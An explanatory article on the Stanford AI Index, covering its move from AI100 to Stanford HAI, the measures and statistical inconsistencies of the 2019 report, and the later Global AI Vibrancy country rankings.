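# The Stanford AI Index's move to Stanford HAI and its expanded 2019 report

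## How the AI Index moved to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI

The AI Index is an annual report that collects data on artificial intelligence, such as the number of papers published, investment in start-ups, course enrolment and how well systems score on standard tests. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford University, started it. The first edition appeared in November 2017 as a project of a larger Stanford programme, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). By December 2018 the Index had moved to the body that became the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report*, published in December 2019, was much bigger. It had nine chapters, and Perrault, Shoham and colleagues (2019) counted three times as many data sets in it as in the previous year's edition.

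### Origins in AI100

AI100 grew out of a panel on the long-term future of AI that Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned in 2008–09 as president of the field's main scientific society. The panel raised more questions than one study could settle, so he proposed a programme that would revisit them over a hundred years. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) explained that he chose a university as the most stable host. He approached Stanford in early 2014, and it accepted that June. Under his plan, a standing committee with rotating membership recruits a panel of experts every five years to spend about a year assessing how AI is advancing and affecting society. The first report, published in September 2016, dealt with life in North American cities in 2030.

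Five years is a long gap between studies in a field that moves as fast as AI. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, recall that AI100's standing committee had expected to spend several years on its first study, but within months AI was drawing so much public attention that the committee had to compress the schedule. Russ Altman, AI100's faculty director, gave a related reason for backing the Index in the launch announcement of 30 November 2017, Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*. He said AI100 wanted "a more continuous set of collected metrics" to supplement its regular reviews, and had been happy to "seed" the project. Shoham sat on AI100's original seven-member standing committee with Altman and with Barbara Grosz, the Harvard computer scientist who chaired it, according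 to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015).

Shoham's own case for the Index had less to do with AI100's timetable than with the lack of data for judging what was going on in AI. At the launch, he said this left people "flying blind" when they talked about the field. A month later, in *Towards the AI Index*, Shoham (2017) argued that because AI was getting so much attention, its researchers had a professional duty to give everyone else a clear account of which areas were progressing, and how quickly. He expected opinions to differ on whether AI would raise productivity or eliminate jobs, and he wanted the Index to provide a factual basis for the argument, openly and without profit.

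He assembled a steering committee of four to run it: himself, Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT and Jack Clark of OpenAI. Their first report was small, with at least 18 measures of academic, industry and open-source activity and public interest, plus some technical scores. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) sorts its contents into "how much" measures, such as conference attendance, and "how good" measures, such as how well computers understand images. The committee added a comparison of trends, a short list of tasks on which machines had approached human performance, and a forum of expert comment.

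The report's headline findings were that active AI start-ups had multiplied 14-fold and venture investment sixfold since 2000, while annual publishing had grown ninefold in 20 years. But one of the most striking figures, a 45-fold increase in enrolment over 30 years, came from a single introductory machine-learning course at Stanford. Shoham conceded at the launch that the report was very US-centric. He also wanted to add government and corporate spending to the venture capital that the committee already counted.

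### The new institute

The idea for Stanford HAI arose separately from the Index, more than a year before it. Its founders, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, describe its origin in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019). Li is a computer scientist who had directed the Stanford AI Lab. Etchemendy is a philosopher and logician who was Stanford's provost in the summer of 2016, when Li told him that the people building AI had backgrounds that were too similar, with too few philosophers, historians and behavioural scientists among them and very few women. In 2017 she took the idea to Stanford's new president, and when Etchemendy stepped down as provost that year, she asked him to direct the project with her. The group they then gathered included Altman, AI100's faculty director.

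Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018), published on 18 October, announced an initiative to create an institute. In it, Li and Etchemendy argued that AI should draw more on the depth of human intelligence, that ongoing study of its effects on society should guide its development, and that it should enhance people's abilities rather than replace them. They wanted the institute to support research across disciplines, train leaders, and bring academics, companies, governments and civil society into one conversation.

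Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI formally launched on 18 March 2019 at a symposium where Bill Gates and the governor of California spoke. Its stated mission was "to advance AI research, education, policy and practice to improve the human condition". Adams reported in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that the institute had 200 participating faculty from all seven of Stanford's schools and planned to hire at least 20 more. It had supported about 50 research teams before it officially opened.

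### When the Index changed hosts

The AI Index moved to Stanford HAI before the institute opened. In August 2018, Grosz and Stone still described the Index as a "complementary effort" that AI100 had begun. Four months later, Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) wrote in the acknowledgements of *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* that the Index was "now hosted at Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute", but their recommended citation named the host as the "Human-Centered AI Initiative". The mismatch fits the timing, since HAI was then still an initiative.

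The change therefore happened between August and December 2018, more likely than not after the October announcement, although the people involved could easily have agreed on it sooner. So the 2019 report was the committee's first after the institute's launch and its second at the institute.

It is less clear what "hosted" meant, because Stanford's descriptions of the arrangement vary. In December 2018 the committee called the Index an independent project under AI100's "umbrella" and looked forward to good relations with both bodies. The *AI Index* page on AI100's site has almost the same wording. In March 2019 Adams listed the Index and AI100 among the organisations with which HAI would "partner", although HAI was already hosting the Index. By December 2019 Perrault and colleagues were calling the Index an "independent initiative" at HAI and crediting AI100 with conceiving it.

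These changes in wording probably don't mean a break with AI100. HAI has since begun administering that older programme too, according to AI100's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

### A larger committee, and no stated reason

The steering committee more than doubled over the same period. Grosz and Stone list seven members as of August 2018, including three newcomers: Etchemendy, Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI (a membership body, more than half of whose members are nonprofits) and James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute. The December report lists nine, adding Grosz and Juan Carlos Niebles of Stanford. The same nine people signed the much larger 2019 report, with Perrault as coordinator and Shoham still chair. The committee had therefore finished this expansion before the institute opened. In January 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) announced six new members of "its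 AI Index Steering Committee".

Etchemendy's arrival is the most suggestive of these changes because he was helping to steer the Index while building the institute that would later house it. He joined between November 2017 and August 2018, before Stanford announced HAI but, by his and Li's account, after she had asked him to co-direct it.

Other people also connected the two. When HAI launched, Altman became one of its associate directors, and its first distinguished fellows included Brynjolfsson, Grosz and Manyika, all members of the Index's committee. Manyika also joined HAI's advisory council, as did Horvitz, the founder of AI100.

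Given this overlap, the move is hardly surprising, but AI100, HAI and the steering committee gave no reason for it in the relevant reports and announcements. The committee and AI100 each recorded the new host in a single sentence, and Li and Etchemendy did not mention the Index in their October 2018 announcement or their launch essay.

The Index may have moved to HAI because its annual measurements suited the institute's goals. HAI's founders wanted a continuing study of AI's effects on society, and the institute hoped to reach policymakers. This is an inference from HAI's stated goals, and it doesn't establish who proposed the move, or whether AI100 was keen to hand the project over or HAI was keen to have it.

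### The 2018 report as a baseline

The December 2018 report is the natural point of comparison for what came next because the same nine people produced it, just as HAI began hosting the Index. It has four parts. The first and by far the longest presents the data, divided as before into volume of activity and technical performance. A section of "other measures" covers government initiatives, milestones in human-level performance, and relationships between trends, including an experimental "AI Vibrancy Index" that combines three trends into one figure. The other two parts are a short discussion of gaps and a long appendix on methods.

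Shoham and colleagues aimed to update the previous year's numbers and add global context where they could. They admitted that the 2017 edition had been "heavily skewed towards North American activities" and attributed this to a shortage of partners abroad. Of the AI papers published in 2017 and indexed in Scopus, Elsevier's database of research publications, 83% came from outside the United States, including 28% from Europe and 25% from China. The committee also gathered enrolment data from universities in other countries, and found that AI and machine-learning courses at Tsinghua University in Beijing had 16 times as many students in 2017 as in 2010. New charts broke down patents by the inventor's region and robot installations by country.

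The correction was only partial. The series on start-ups and venture capital still covered only the US. The overview of government initiatives covered the US, China and "Europe", by which the committee meant the EU, the UK and France. Of the 2,135 respondents to a McKinsey survey on how companies were adopting AI, only 35 were in China, compared with 479 in North America and 803 in Europe. The committee sometimes had to warn readers not to compare countries even when their numbers looked comparable. For instance, it counted mentions of AI by whole event or conversation in the US Congress, but by individual comment in the UK Parliament.

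The paper totals in the 2017 and 2018 reports also aren't directly comparable. In 2017 the committee counted AI papers only if Scopus also classed them as computer science, but in 2018 it dropped that condition. The 2018 report also uses two definitions of an AI paper. To measure growth since 1996, the committee searched Scopus for the phrase "artificial intelligence". For most of the regional charts, it relied on Elsevier, whose staff had drawn up a list of about 800 keywords and then trained a classifier on 1,500 hand-picked publications to remove false matches, such as biology papers about neural networks.

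The technical scores also had a continuity problem because ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, had ended in 2017. After that, the organisers no longer scored entries on hidden test images. The committee continued the series using results that researchers had published on an older, openly available set of images. It acknowledged that real progress is harder to establish once a competition ends.

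It also added newer benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing systems. One was GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks released in May 2018. By October, the best system had closed about half the gap between the first published baseline and the estimated score of a non-expert human. The committee also added four milestones from 2018 to its list of human-level milestones, including a Microsoft system for translating Chinese news into English. It cautioned that such achievements give no information about how a system would do on other tasks.

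In the closing discussion, "What's Missing?", three outside experts proposed additions to the Index. Francesca Rossi, of IBM and the University of Padova, asked for measures of common-sense reasoning and of deep language understanding, which question-answering systems still lacked. She also wanted the Index to track cooperation between people and machines, perhaps by counting systems that support a human decision-maker. She suggested tracking research on cause and effect by searching the titles of conference papers.

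Rodney Brooks of MIT criticized the report's use of industrial robot shipments to measure progress in AI. He wrote that most industrial robots contain little or no AI. If he was right, the committee's finding that annual robot installations in China had risen 500% since 2012 was evidence about manufacturing rather than AI. He suggested counting drones or home robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which do have an AI component.

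Toby Walsh, of UNSW Sydney and TU Berlin, asked for figures on government and corporate investment, broken down by country, which Shoham had also wanted a year earlier. Walsh also asked for data on how militaries were developing and adopting AI, above all in fully autonomous weapons. In 2019, the committee thanked the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots among its data contributors.

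## What the 2019 report measured and how reliable its figures were

The 2019 report met some of the requests that outside experts had made a year earlier. Toby Walsh had asked for data on military AI, and Perrault and colleagues added a section on autonomous weapons. Walsh had also wanted government spending broken down by country, but the report gave figures only for the United States because reliable figures for other countries were hard to obtain. Perrault and colleagues expected US federal agencies to spend $4.98 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020. About $4 billion of this was an estimate by Bloomberg Government, which had searched the Pentagon's budget request for AI-related keywords. The government's own total left out defence for national security reasons.

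Rodney Brooks's objection to counting industrial robots had less effect. The committee kept the count, repeated an earlier warning that it doesn't show how many of the robots use AI, and listed his criticism among the open questions at the end of the section.

### The nine chapters

The committee replaced the long data section of 2018 with nine chapters.

| Chapter | Main data | Place in the 2018 report |
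|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Papers, citations, patents, popularity of AI software | Already a main subject |
| Conferences | Attendance, accepted papers, papers on ethics | Short section |
| Technical performance | Benchmark scores, training time and cost, computing power | Already a main subject |
| The economy | Jobs, skills, investment, company adoption, robots | Already a main subject |
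| Education | Online and university courses, PhDs, faculty | Short section |
| Autonomous systems | Self-driving tests and crashes, weapons | New |
| Public perception | Mentions of AI by officials and companies, web searches, news | Short section |
| Societal considerations | Ethical principles, news about AI ethics, uses for development goals | New |
| National strategies and global AI vibrancy | Strategy documents, comparisons of countries | New as a chapter |

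The 2018 report included an overview of government initiatives, but the committee analysed dozens of documents to cover national strategies in 2019. The chapters differ greatly in length, with 35 pages on the economy and nine on autonomous systems. Most of the figures came from companies and research bodies, some of which also sponsored the Index.

The seventh chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2019 AI Index Report* (2019) counts how often central bankers, legislators and company executives mentioned AI, and adds data on web searches and news coverage. It contains no opinion poll, so the report's description of the chapter as covering "public perception of central banks, global governments, and the corporate world" is misleading.

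### Papers and patents

Most of the first chapter is bibliometrics, which measures research by counting publications and citations. In Scopus, Elsevier's database, AI accounted for less than 1% of articles in the late 1990s and 3% of journal publications in 2018. Its share of conference papers rose from around 3% to 9%. In the chapter, Perrault and colleagues correctly described this as a threefold increase in share, which is a rise of 200%, but in the report's opening highlights they wrote that the "volume" of AI papers had grown by more than 300%.

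The committee's claim about volume could still be true. If AI's share of papers tripled while publishing in all fields grew by a third over the 20 years, the number of AI papers would have quadrupled. That much overall growth is plausible. But the committee supported its claim with figures for share, so a reader can't use them to check the growth in volume.

The choice of database also changes which region appears to lead. In Scopus, China produced 28% of AI papers in 2018 and Europe just over 27%. The committee nevertheless wrote that Europe had "consistently been the largest publisher". In Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft compiled by crawling the web, East Asia and the Pacific produced 37% of journal papers in 2018, Europe and Central Asia 24% and North America 22%. The gap was smaller for conference papers, with East Asia at 33%, North America at 27% and Europe at 26%.

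The Scopus and Microsoft figures were produced using different methods. The Scopus figures compare one country with a group of 44 European ones, while the Microsoft figures use the World Bank's regions, so "East Asia" includes far more than China. Elsevier counted a paper with authors in two regions once for each region, whereas Microsoft divided the credit for each paper among its authors' countries. The two companies also defined AI differently. Microsoft treated computer vision and language processing as neighbouring fields rather than parts of AI, although it could adjust the boundary for particular uses.

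Neither count measures influence. According to Elsevier, US authors' AI papers received 40% more citations than the world average after adjusting for age, subject and type of publication, while European authors' papers received close to the average number. China's citation score was rising, but the US score was still about 50% higher.

AI papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review, increased more than twentyfold between 2010 and 2019. The committee warned in the technical appendix that some of this growth came from the site's efforts to attract papers and from researchers' changing habits, so the increase doesn't measure growth in research.

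The patent figures need more caution than the highlights suggest. The committee reported that North America accounted for over 60% of citations to AI patents between 2014 and 2018, East Asia for 22% and Europe for 17%. A note under the chart lists the country as unknown for 37.2% of citations. Because the three regional shares already add up to about 99%, they must exclude those citations. North America's known share of all the citations would be about 38%.

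### Jobs, investment and students

Perrault and colleagues gave two figures in the highlights for AI's share of US job postings in 2019, 1.32% and 0.8%, without explaining the difference. The higher figure is for October alone and seems to be a sum of separate skill categories. In the chapter, machine learning accounts for 0.51% of that month's postings, "artificial intelligence" for 0.28%, and four smaller categories for another 0.46%, which adds up to 1.25%. The lower figure covers all of 2019 and comes from Burning Glass Technologies, a company that analyses job advertisements.

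The state figures suggest that 0.8% is the better national estimate. Between 2018 and September 2019, AI's share was highest in Washington state, at almost 1.4%, and exceeded 1% in only four other states and the District of Columbia. Most states were between 0.2% and 1%. A national share of 1.32% would be almost as high as Washington's.

For other countries, the committee relied mainly on LinkedIn, whose data showed AI hiring growing fastest since 2015–16 in Singapore, Brazil, Australia, Canada and India. The ranking does not measure the size of each country's AI workforce. LinkedIn normally included only countries where its members made up at least roughly 40% of the labour force, but it made exceptions for China and India because of their economic importance.

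Investment data now covered the world rather than only the US. Funding for AI start-ups rose from $1.3 billion in 2010 to $40.4 billion in 2018, counting companies that had raised more than $400,000. The label "AI" is the data's weak point because, as the committee acknowledged, a company included might produce AI, merely use it, or have no real involvement with it. The 2014 jump in the report's chart of corporate investment, for example, reflects the stock-market flotation of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer.

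The report also presented some investment figures incorrectly. According to the highlights, self-driving vehicles received $7.7 billion "over the last year", or 9.9% of the total, but a chart note gives the period as January 2018 to October 2019. The percentage confirms the longer period, because start-up funding for 2018 and the first ten months of 2019 comes to $77.8 billion, of which $7.7 billion is 9.9%. The committee also put average funding per Chinese start-up at $34.1 million and called this 296% more than the global average of $12.6 million, when it is actually 171% more.

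For graduate students, the main source was the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of North American computing departments. AI had become the most popular specialism, accounting for over 21% of computing PhDs in 2018. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry had risen from 21% in 2004 to over 62% in 2018. These two figures cover somewhat different graduates, because the survey grouped AI with robotics until 2007, and departments were instructed in 2016 to include machine learning under AI.

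Course enrolments were harder to generalise from. Stanford's introductory AI course grew fivefold between 2012 and 2018, and an introductory machine-learning course at the University of Illinois grew twelvefold between 2010 and 2018. The committee found that growth depended more on the school than on its location. Some universities said they had run out of places, so enrolment may understate demand.

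### Benchmarks and computing power

Benchmark scores from different years are comparable only if the test stays the same. Perrault and colleagues did not meet this condition when they reported that the time needed to train an image-recognition system on rented cloud computers had fallen from about three hours in October 2017 to 88 seconds in July 2019.

The earlier figure came from DAWNBench, a Stanford project that timed training until a system reached 93% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the correct label was among its five best guesses for 93% of images. The 88-second result came from another benchmark, MLPerf, which used "top-1" accuracy, where only the best guess counts. The committee disclosed the switch in a note under the chart but not in the highlights.

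The starting point is also uncertain. On the next page, the committee wrote that the first DAWNBench entry, also from October 2017, took over 13 days and cost $2,323. Training time fell about 120-fold if the starting point is three hours, but more than 12,000-fold if it is 13 days. The lowest cost in the series was about $12, but that result dates from September 2018, so it can't support the highlight's claim that cost fell similarly over "the same period". Training did become much faster, and results from private computing systems followed a similar trend, but the exact size of the improvement is much less certain.

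The language scores rose so quickly that researchers had to replace the tests. In June 2019, 13 months after the release of GLUE, which the committee had added in 2018, a system passed the estimated score of non-expert humans. GLUE's creators had already released a harder successor, SuperGLUE, that May. Within five months, Google's T5 model scored 88.9 on it, about one point below the human baseline.

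Sam Bowman, whose group at New York University developed both tests, told the committee that researchers were solving such challenges almost as fast as they could invent them. But he said "we haven't solved language understanding yet in any satisfying way", because the systems had clear weaknesses that researchers had no fair way to quantify. The committee added that a successful model might be exploiting statistical patterns in the test data, or might do well on some tasks but reason badly on others.

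Other tests in the chapter supported this caution. On a set of school science questions that two simple word-matching methods had answered incorrectly, the best system scored 67.7%, compared with 85.4% on the easier questions. The Omniglot Challenge tests how well a system learns new concepts from few examples. Over three years, researchers had made notable progress on one of its tasks but less on the other four. The committee included both tests in its highlights, which gave a fairer account of language and reasoning than of training speed.

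The report's claim about computing power was broader than the evidence. The committee wrote in the highlights that computing for AI had doubled every two years before 2012, matching Moore's Law, and every 3.4 months since. OpenAI, where committee member Jack Clark worked, did the analysis by plotting the computation behind selected AI results against their publication dates and fitting a line. It counted the operations directly when a system's developers had published enough detail. Otherwise it estimated them from the number of chips and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at 33% of capacity. The 3.4-month figure therefore describes the largest training runs, as the committee explained in the chapter, rather than AI computing in general.

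The series also appears to have ended well before the report was published. OpenAI found a 300,000-fold increase since 2012, or about 18 doublings. At 3.4 months each, these would take just over five years and end in 2017 or early 2018. The figures are therefore no evidence that the pace continued until December 2019.

There was good reason to doubt that this growth could continue for long. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing about 11.5-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold for doubling every two years. Developers would have to make up most of the difference with more chips, more specialised chips or longer training, and the cost would eventually exceed any budget.

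### Surveys and text analysis

The report's best-known survey result came from McKinsey, which asked 2,360 people about their own organisations. Of these, 58% said their company used AI in at least one function or business unit, up from 47% in 2018. A company could meet this low threshold with one project in one department. Only 30% reported using AI in several parts of the business, up from 21%. Perrault and colleagues called the sample "large companies" in the highlights but not in the chapter.

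The highlights similarly changed the findings on risk, giving 19% as the share of large companies taking steps to make their algorithms' decisions explainable and 13% as the share addressing fairness. The chapter's discussion of risks begins with respondents whose companies had already adopted AI, and these percentages probably refer to the same group. If so, the share of all companies taking such steps would be lower.

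To find out which ethical problems concerned organisations, the accounting firm PwC collected 110 documents on ethical AI and kept the 59 that set out principles. It identified 12 themes using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. Fairness appeared in all 11 documents from technology companies, and "interpretability and explainability" appeared in 95% of the 19 from associations and consortiums. With groups this small, one document can change a percentage by five to nine points. The committee noted that the 12 themes omitted justice, poverty reduction and inequality. The themes also show only what organisations wrote about, which may bear little relation to their actions.

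PwC also used topic modelling on national and global AI strategies, and found academic partnerships in 94% of them. The committee gave the number of documents as 37 in the text and 48 under the chart. The higher number fits better, because the rarest topic appeared in 2% of documents and one document out of 37 would be nearly 3%. PwC included only documents available in English, which limits what the results show about countries that published in other languages.

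Language also limited the news analysis. Quid, a text-analysis company, searched English-language news sites and blogs for articles about AI ethics published between August 2018 and August 2019. Its software selected the 10,000 most relevant and grouped 3,661 unique articles into seven themes. The largest theme was guidelines and frameworks, at 32%, followed by data privacy at 14% and facial recognition at 13%. The committee also compared countries, reporting for example that 44% of Chinese news on the subject focused on safety and security. Since Quid searched only English sources, that figure is weak evidence of what most people in China were reading.

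The claim that AI could help with all 17 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals rested on a McKinsey collection of about 160 possible uses. McKinsey had found some deployment of AI for only about a third of these uses. The committee said so in the chapter and acknowledged in the highlights that obstacles remained.

### The highlights and the supporting material

Mistakes in the highlights matter because other people repeat them. Price (2019) repeated several in *Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Releases AI Index 2019 Report*, which announced the 291-page report. One was the claim of a "significant increase" in AI-related legislation in official records "around the world". Perrault and colleagues had data from three countries. For the US, they counted proposed laws and official reports that mentioned AI, as well as mentions in congressional transcripts.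 For Canada and the UK, they counted only mentions in parliamentary debates, which fell in 2019 after peaking in 2018.

Price also repeated the finding that women made up less than 20% of new faculty hires in 2018. In the education chapter, the committee put women at slightly over 21% of new tenure-track hires. The two figures may cover different groups of staff, but the highlight doesn't specify which group it covers.

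The treatment of self-driving cars was more seriously unbalanced. In the only highlight on autonomous systems, the committee claimed that both the miles driven and the number of companies testing in California had grown more than sevenfold between 2015 and 2018. The number of companies did grow about sevenfold, but miles grew only fourfold. The committee also left a more important result from the same chapter out of the highlights. In 2018, the cars had 46 crashes in autonomous mode, or 22.4 per million miles, which was about 5.5 times the estimated rate for human drivers, even after an adjustment for unreported crashes.

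In most of the accidents, a human driver rear-ended a self-driving car, and most of the damage was minor. But the engineer Roger McCarthy told the committee that the true accident rate was probably higher, because official forms could miss crashes in which the driver had switched off the autonomous mode moments before. The cars had also driven mostly in good conditions.

Readers can find many of these problems because the committee published so much supporting material. It released the underlying data and high-resolution charts in a public online folder. The technical appendix begins on page 182 and takes up more than a third of the report. It includes definitions, search terms, links to some of the code and warnings about particular sources. The committee also released a search tool for the full text of arXiv papers.

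The report describes its data as "rigorously-vetted", but the committee did not necessarily check all of it. According to the appendix, Elsevier chose the keywords and counted the papers for the Scopus figures without the committee's involvement. The appendix is also inconsistent in places. It defines a large conference as one with at least 2,000 attendees in 2018, while the chapter defines it as one with more than 3,000 in 2019.

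Most chapters close with "Measurement Questions", in which the committee listed problems it couldn't yet solve. It asked, for example, how to measure progress on tasks that current systems can't do at all, since most benchmarks exist because someone can build a system that partly succeeds. It also called for common definitions of AI jobs, skills and investment, and for better reporting of failures by self-driving car companies. The chapters on public perception and national strategies have no such section, although the committee wrote that every chapter ended with one.

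## The country comparison tool and the 2019 workshop on measuring AI

The committee had tried combining its data into a single number before, in the AI Vibrancy Index of its 2017 and 2018 reports. Stanford HAI calls the index an "exploratory measure" of how lively AI was as a field. It covered AI papers, enrolment in introductory AI and machine-learning courses, and venture investment in start-ups. These come in different units, so in the 2018 edition the committee expressed each series as growth since 2010 and gave the three equal weight.

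Equal weights didn't give the three series equal influence. Suppose that papers double, enrolment quadruples and investment grows twelvefold. The average is 6, and investment accounts for 11 of the 15 units of growth. The AI Index (2018) acknowledged that venture investment, the fastest-growing series, largely drove the result, and encouraged readers to download the data and choose their own weights. VentureBeat (2017) had pointed out that the 2017 report's two slight declines were in venture investment and the Vibrancy Index.

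Readers also couldn't use the index to compare countries, because its enrolment and investment figures came only from the US. In 2019 the committee built a country comparison tool.

### How the Global AI Vibrancy Tool works

The Global AI Vibrancy Tool was a website that compared 28 countries on 34 indicators. Perrault and colleagues sorted the indicators into three groups, or "pillars". Research and development had 21, mostly counts of papers, patents and citations. The economy had 10, covering skills, hiring, start-up funding and industrial robots. Inclusion had only three, all about women in AI. (The chapter elsewhere gives inclusion five indicators, for a total of 36, but the full list in the appendix has 34.)

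The committee included a country if it had data on at least 24 of the 34 indicators, and generally used the latest figure from 2015 to 2018. It also required each indicator to cover at least 28 of 123 countries, which it described as a 50% threshold, although 28 out of 123 is 23%.

The next step was to put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

scaled value = 100 × (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

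The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values that any country has for that indicator, so the leading country always gets 100. A weighted sum of the scaled values gives the score for each pillar, and a weighted sum of the pillars gives the total:

AI vibrancy = W1 × (research and development) + W2 × (economy) + W3 × (inclusion)

Users could set the weight of each indicator separately or press one of three buttons, which gave all indicators equal weight, counted only national totals, or counted only per-person figures.

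In an invented example, this choice decides which country ranks first. AI papers range from 0 to 50,000 across all countries, and investment per person ranges from $0 to $100. Arland publishes 40,000 papers and attracts $30 per person, so its scaled values are 80 and 30. Borland publishes 10,000 papers and attracts $70 per person, so its values are 20 and 70. With equal weights, Arland leads by 55 to 45. If investment counts three times as much as papers, Borland leads by 57.5 to 42.5. Borland leads whenever investment carries more than 60% of the weight.

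The equal-weights button wasn't neutral either, because it gave more than half the weight to one company's publication data. Eighteen of the 34 indicators came from Microsoft Academic Graph and measured papers, patents, and their citations and references, each as a total and per person.

Missing data caused another problem. The committee left gaps blank rather than estimate the figures, which kept the method transparent, but it is unclear from the chapter and appendix how the gaps affected a country's score. Averaging the remaining indicators would in effect treat the country as if it had done equally well on the missing ones, while adding them up would count each gap as zero. The difference mattered most for China, which had no data for any of the three inclusion indicators.

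### The claim about the US and China

Perrault and colleagues offered no official ranking. They wrote in their introduction that a single list was tempting but that country comparisons are "notoriously tricky", so they preferred to let readers decide what mattered. They also claimed that the tool helped dispel the impression that AI was largely a contest between the US and China, citing Finland's AI education, India's AI skills, Singapore's well-organised government support and Israel's private investment per person.

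The chapter prints scores for eight countries, which allow a partial test. These are the 2018 figures for five of them:

| Indicator | US | China | India | France | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, total | 100 | 80 | 20 | 11 | 5 |
| Conference papers per person | 33 | 6 | 2 | 17 | 87 |
| Journal papers, total | 80 | 100 | 28 | 9 | 3 |
| Journal papers per person | 40 | 12 | 3 | 21 | 100 |
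| Start-up funding, total | 100 | 77 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Start-up funding per person | 37 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 65 |
| AI skills across occupations | 76 | 60 | 100 | 34 | 32 |

Switching from totals to per-person figures nearly reverses the rankings. Singapore goes from 3 to 100 on journal papers, while China drops from 100 to 12. The committee was right that smaller countries do very well for their size, and that India leads on at least one measure not adjusted for population.

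But people who describe AI as a US-China contest usually mean that these two countries have most of the money, researchers and companies, and the totals support that view. None of the other six countries scored above 4 on start-up funding. Israel isn't among the eight, but a high figure per person in a small country wouldn't change the totals much. The Singapore example also can't have come from the tool, because none of the tool's 34 indicators measures government support.

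Patents were an exception. China scored only 8 on total AI patents, compared with 84 for the US and 19 for France. Five years later, a new version of the tool, which took its patent data from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, showed China granting nearly three times as many AI patents as the US. Chinese patenting grew, but a reversal this large suggests that the 2019 source was missing many Chinese patents.

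### National strategies

Since the tool had no indicator for policy, the committee described national policies separately. Each of the eight countries has a page of milestones next to its scores. France had announced €1.5 billion for AI and Germany €3 billion, and China aimed to lead the world by 2030. Brazil had no dedicated AI strategy, but its digital technology plans included AI.

The appendix covers 26 countries. Fifteen already had strategies or policies in place, six were developing a strategy, and five had related activity but no strategy. The entries vary a lot in substance, and Saudi Arabia's only entry is that it was the first country to grant citizenship to a robot.

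The documents behind PwC's analysis of strategy topics are even more mixed. The appendix lists 50, which matches neither total in the chapter, and labels 29 "Global" rather than assigning them to a country. Many are academic or think-tank papers, including one on AI and nuclear war and a well-known study of which jobs computers might take over. The list also includes the AI Index's own 2017 report. The prominence of academic partnerships in PwC's results therefore partly reflects what researchers write about, so it's poor evidence of governments' priorities.

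### From no ranking to a published one

By November 2024 the Index was publishing the kind of ranking it had avoided in 2019. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) presented a version of the tool with 36 countries, 42 indicators and eight pillars. Perrault, Shoham and Etchemendy, who had all signed the 2019 report, were among the co-authors. The paper ranked the US first for 2023 with 70.06 points, followed by China with 40.17, the UK with 27.21 and India with 25.54.

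Users could still change the weights, but they now started from defaults set by the Index. Four senior team members each assigned weights from 0 to 10, and the tool used the median. The team considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them lower weights because the data covered too few countries, so the default ranking partly reflects data availability.

Fattorini and colleagues also changed how they handled missing data, filling each gap with the median for all countries that year. This tends to help weak countries that publish little data and to penalise strong ones that do the same. They acknowledged that gaps could distort comparisons over time, and suggested that a future version might let users test other ways of filling them.

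The team acknowledged the ranking's limits. Only about nine points separated the UK in third place from Singapore in tenth, so small changes in the weights could reorder the countries between them. The United Arab Emirates beat France to fifth place by 0.18 points. An unusual year could also change a country's rank, and the team planned to introduce averages over three or five years.

A per-person version again produced a different order, with Luxembourg first, Singapore second and the US third. The main ranking combined totals with rates such as AI hiring and the concentration of AI talent, which is how Luxembourg came within a point of China on the sub-index for economic competitiveness.

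The team defended the tool by saying that it focused on AI, whereas rival indices relied on general indicators such as internet use or total research spending. This is only partly true, because the new infrastructure pillar consisted of semiconductor-related exports, supercomputers, computing capacity and internet speed, none of which is specific to AI.

HAI's publicity was less cautious than the paper. The institute headlined its article *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) and its press release *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*. In the article, Vanessa Parli, HAI's director of research, said that among national AI indices the tool was "unique in allowing users to adjust weights". But Fattorini and colleagues' comparison table lists the Global AI Index, produced by the news company Tortoise Media, as customisable too. HAI also dated the tool's launch to 2017,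 probably confusing it with the old AI Vibrancy Index.

The next release shows how unstable the middle of the ranking is. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and reduced the number of indicators. The US scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. Outlook Business and Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* reported that India had risen from seventh place to third in a year, and the UK from sixth to fifth.

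But the 2024 edition had put India fourth and the UK third for 2023, so the revision had evidently changed that year's results as well. Compared with the originally published ranking, India rose one place and the UK fell two. The Hitavada's *India* (2025) left this out of its headline, which announced that India was the world's third "most competitive" AI power.

The top two places are much more secure, because a rival index also ranks the US first and China second. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state research institute, compiles that index with Peking University and scores 46 countries on 41 indicators. In the 2026 edition, the US scored 78.44 points and China 60.49, with the third country 20.5 points behind China (刘, 2026, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*).

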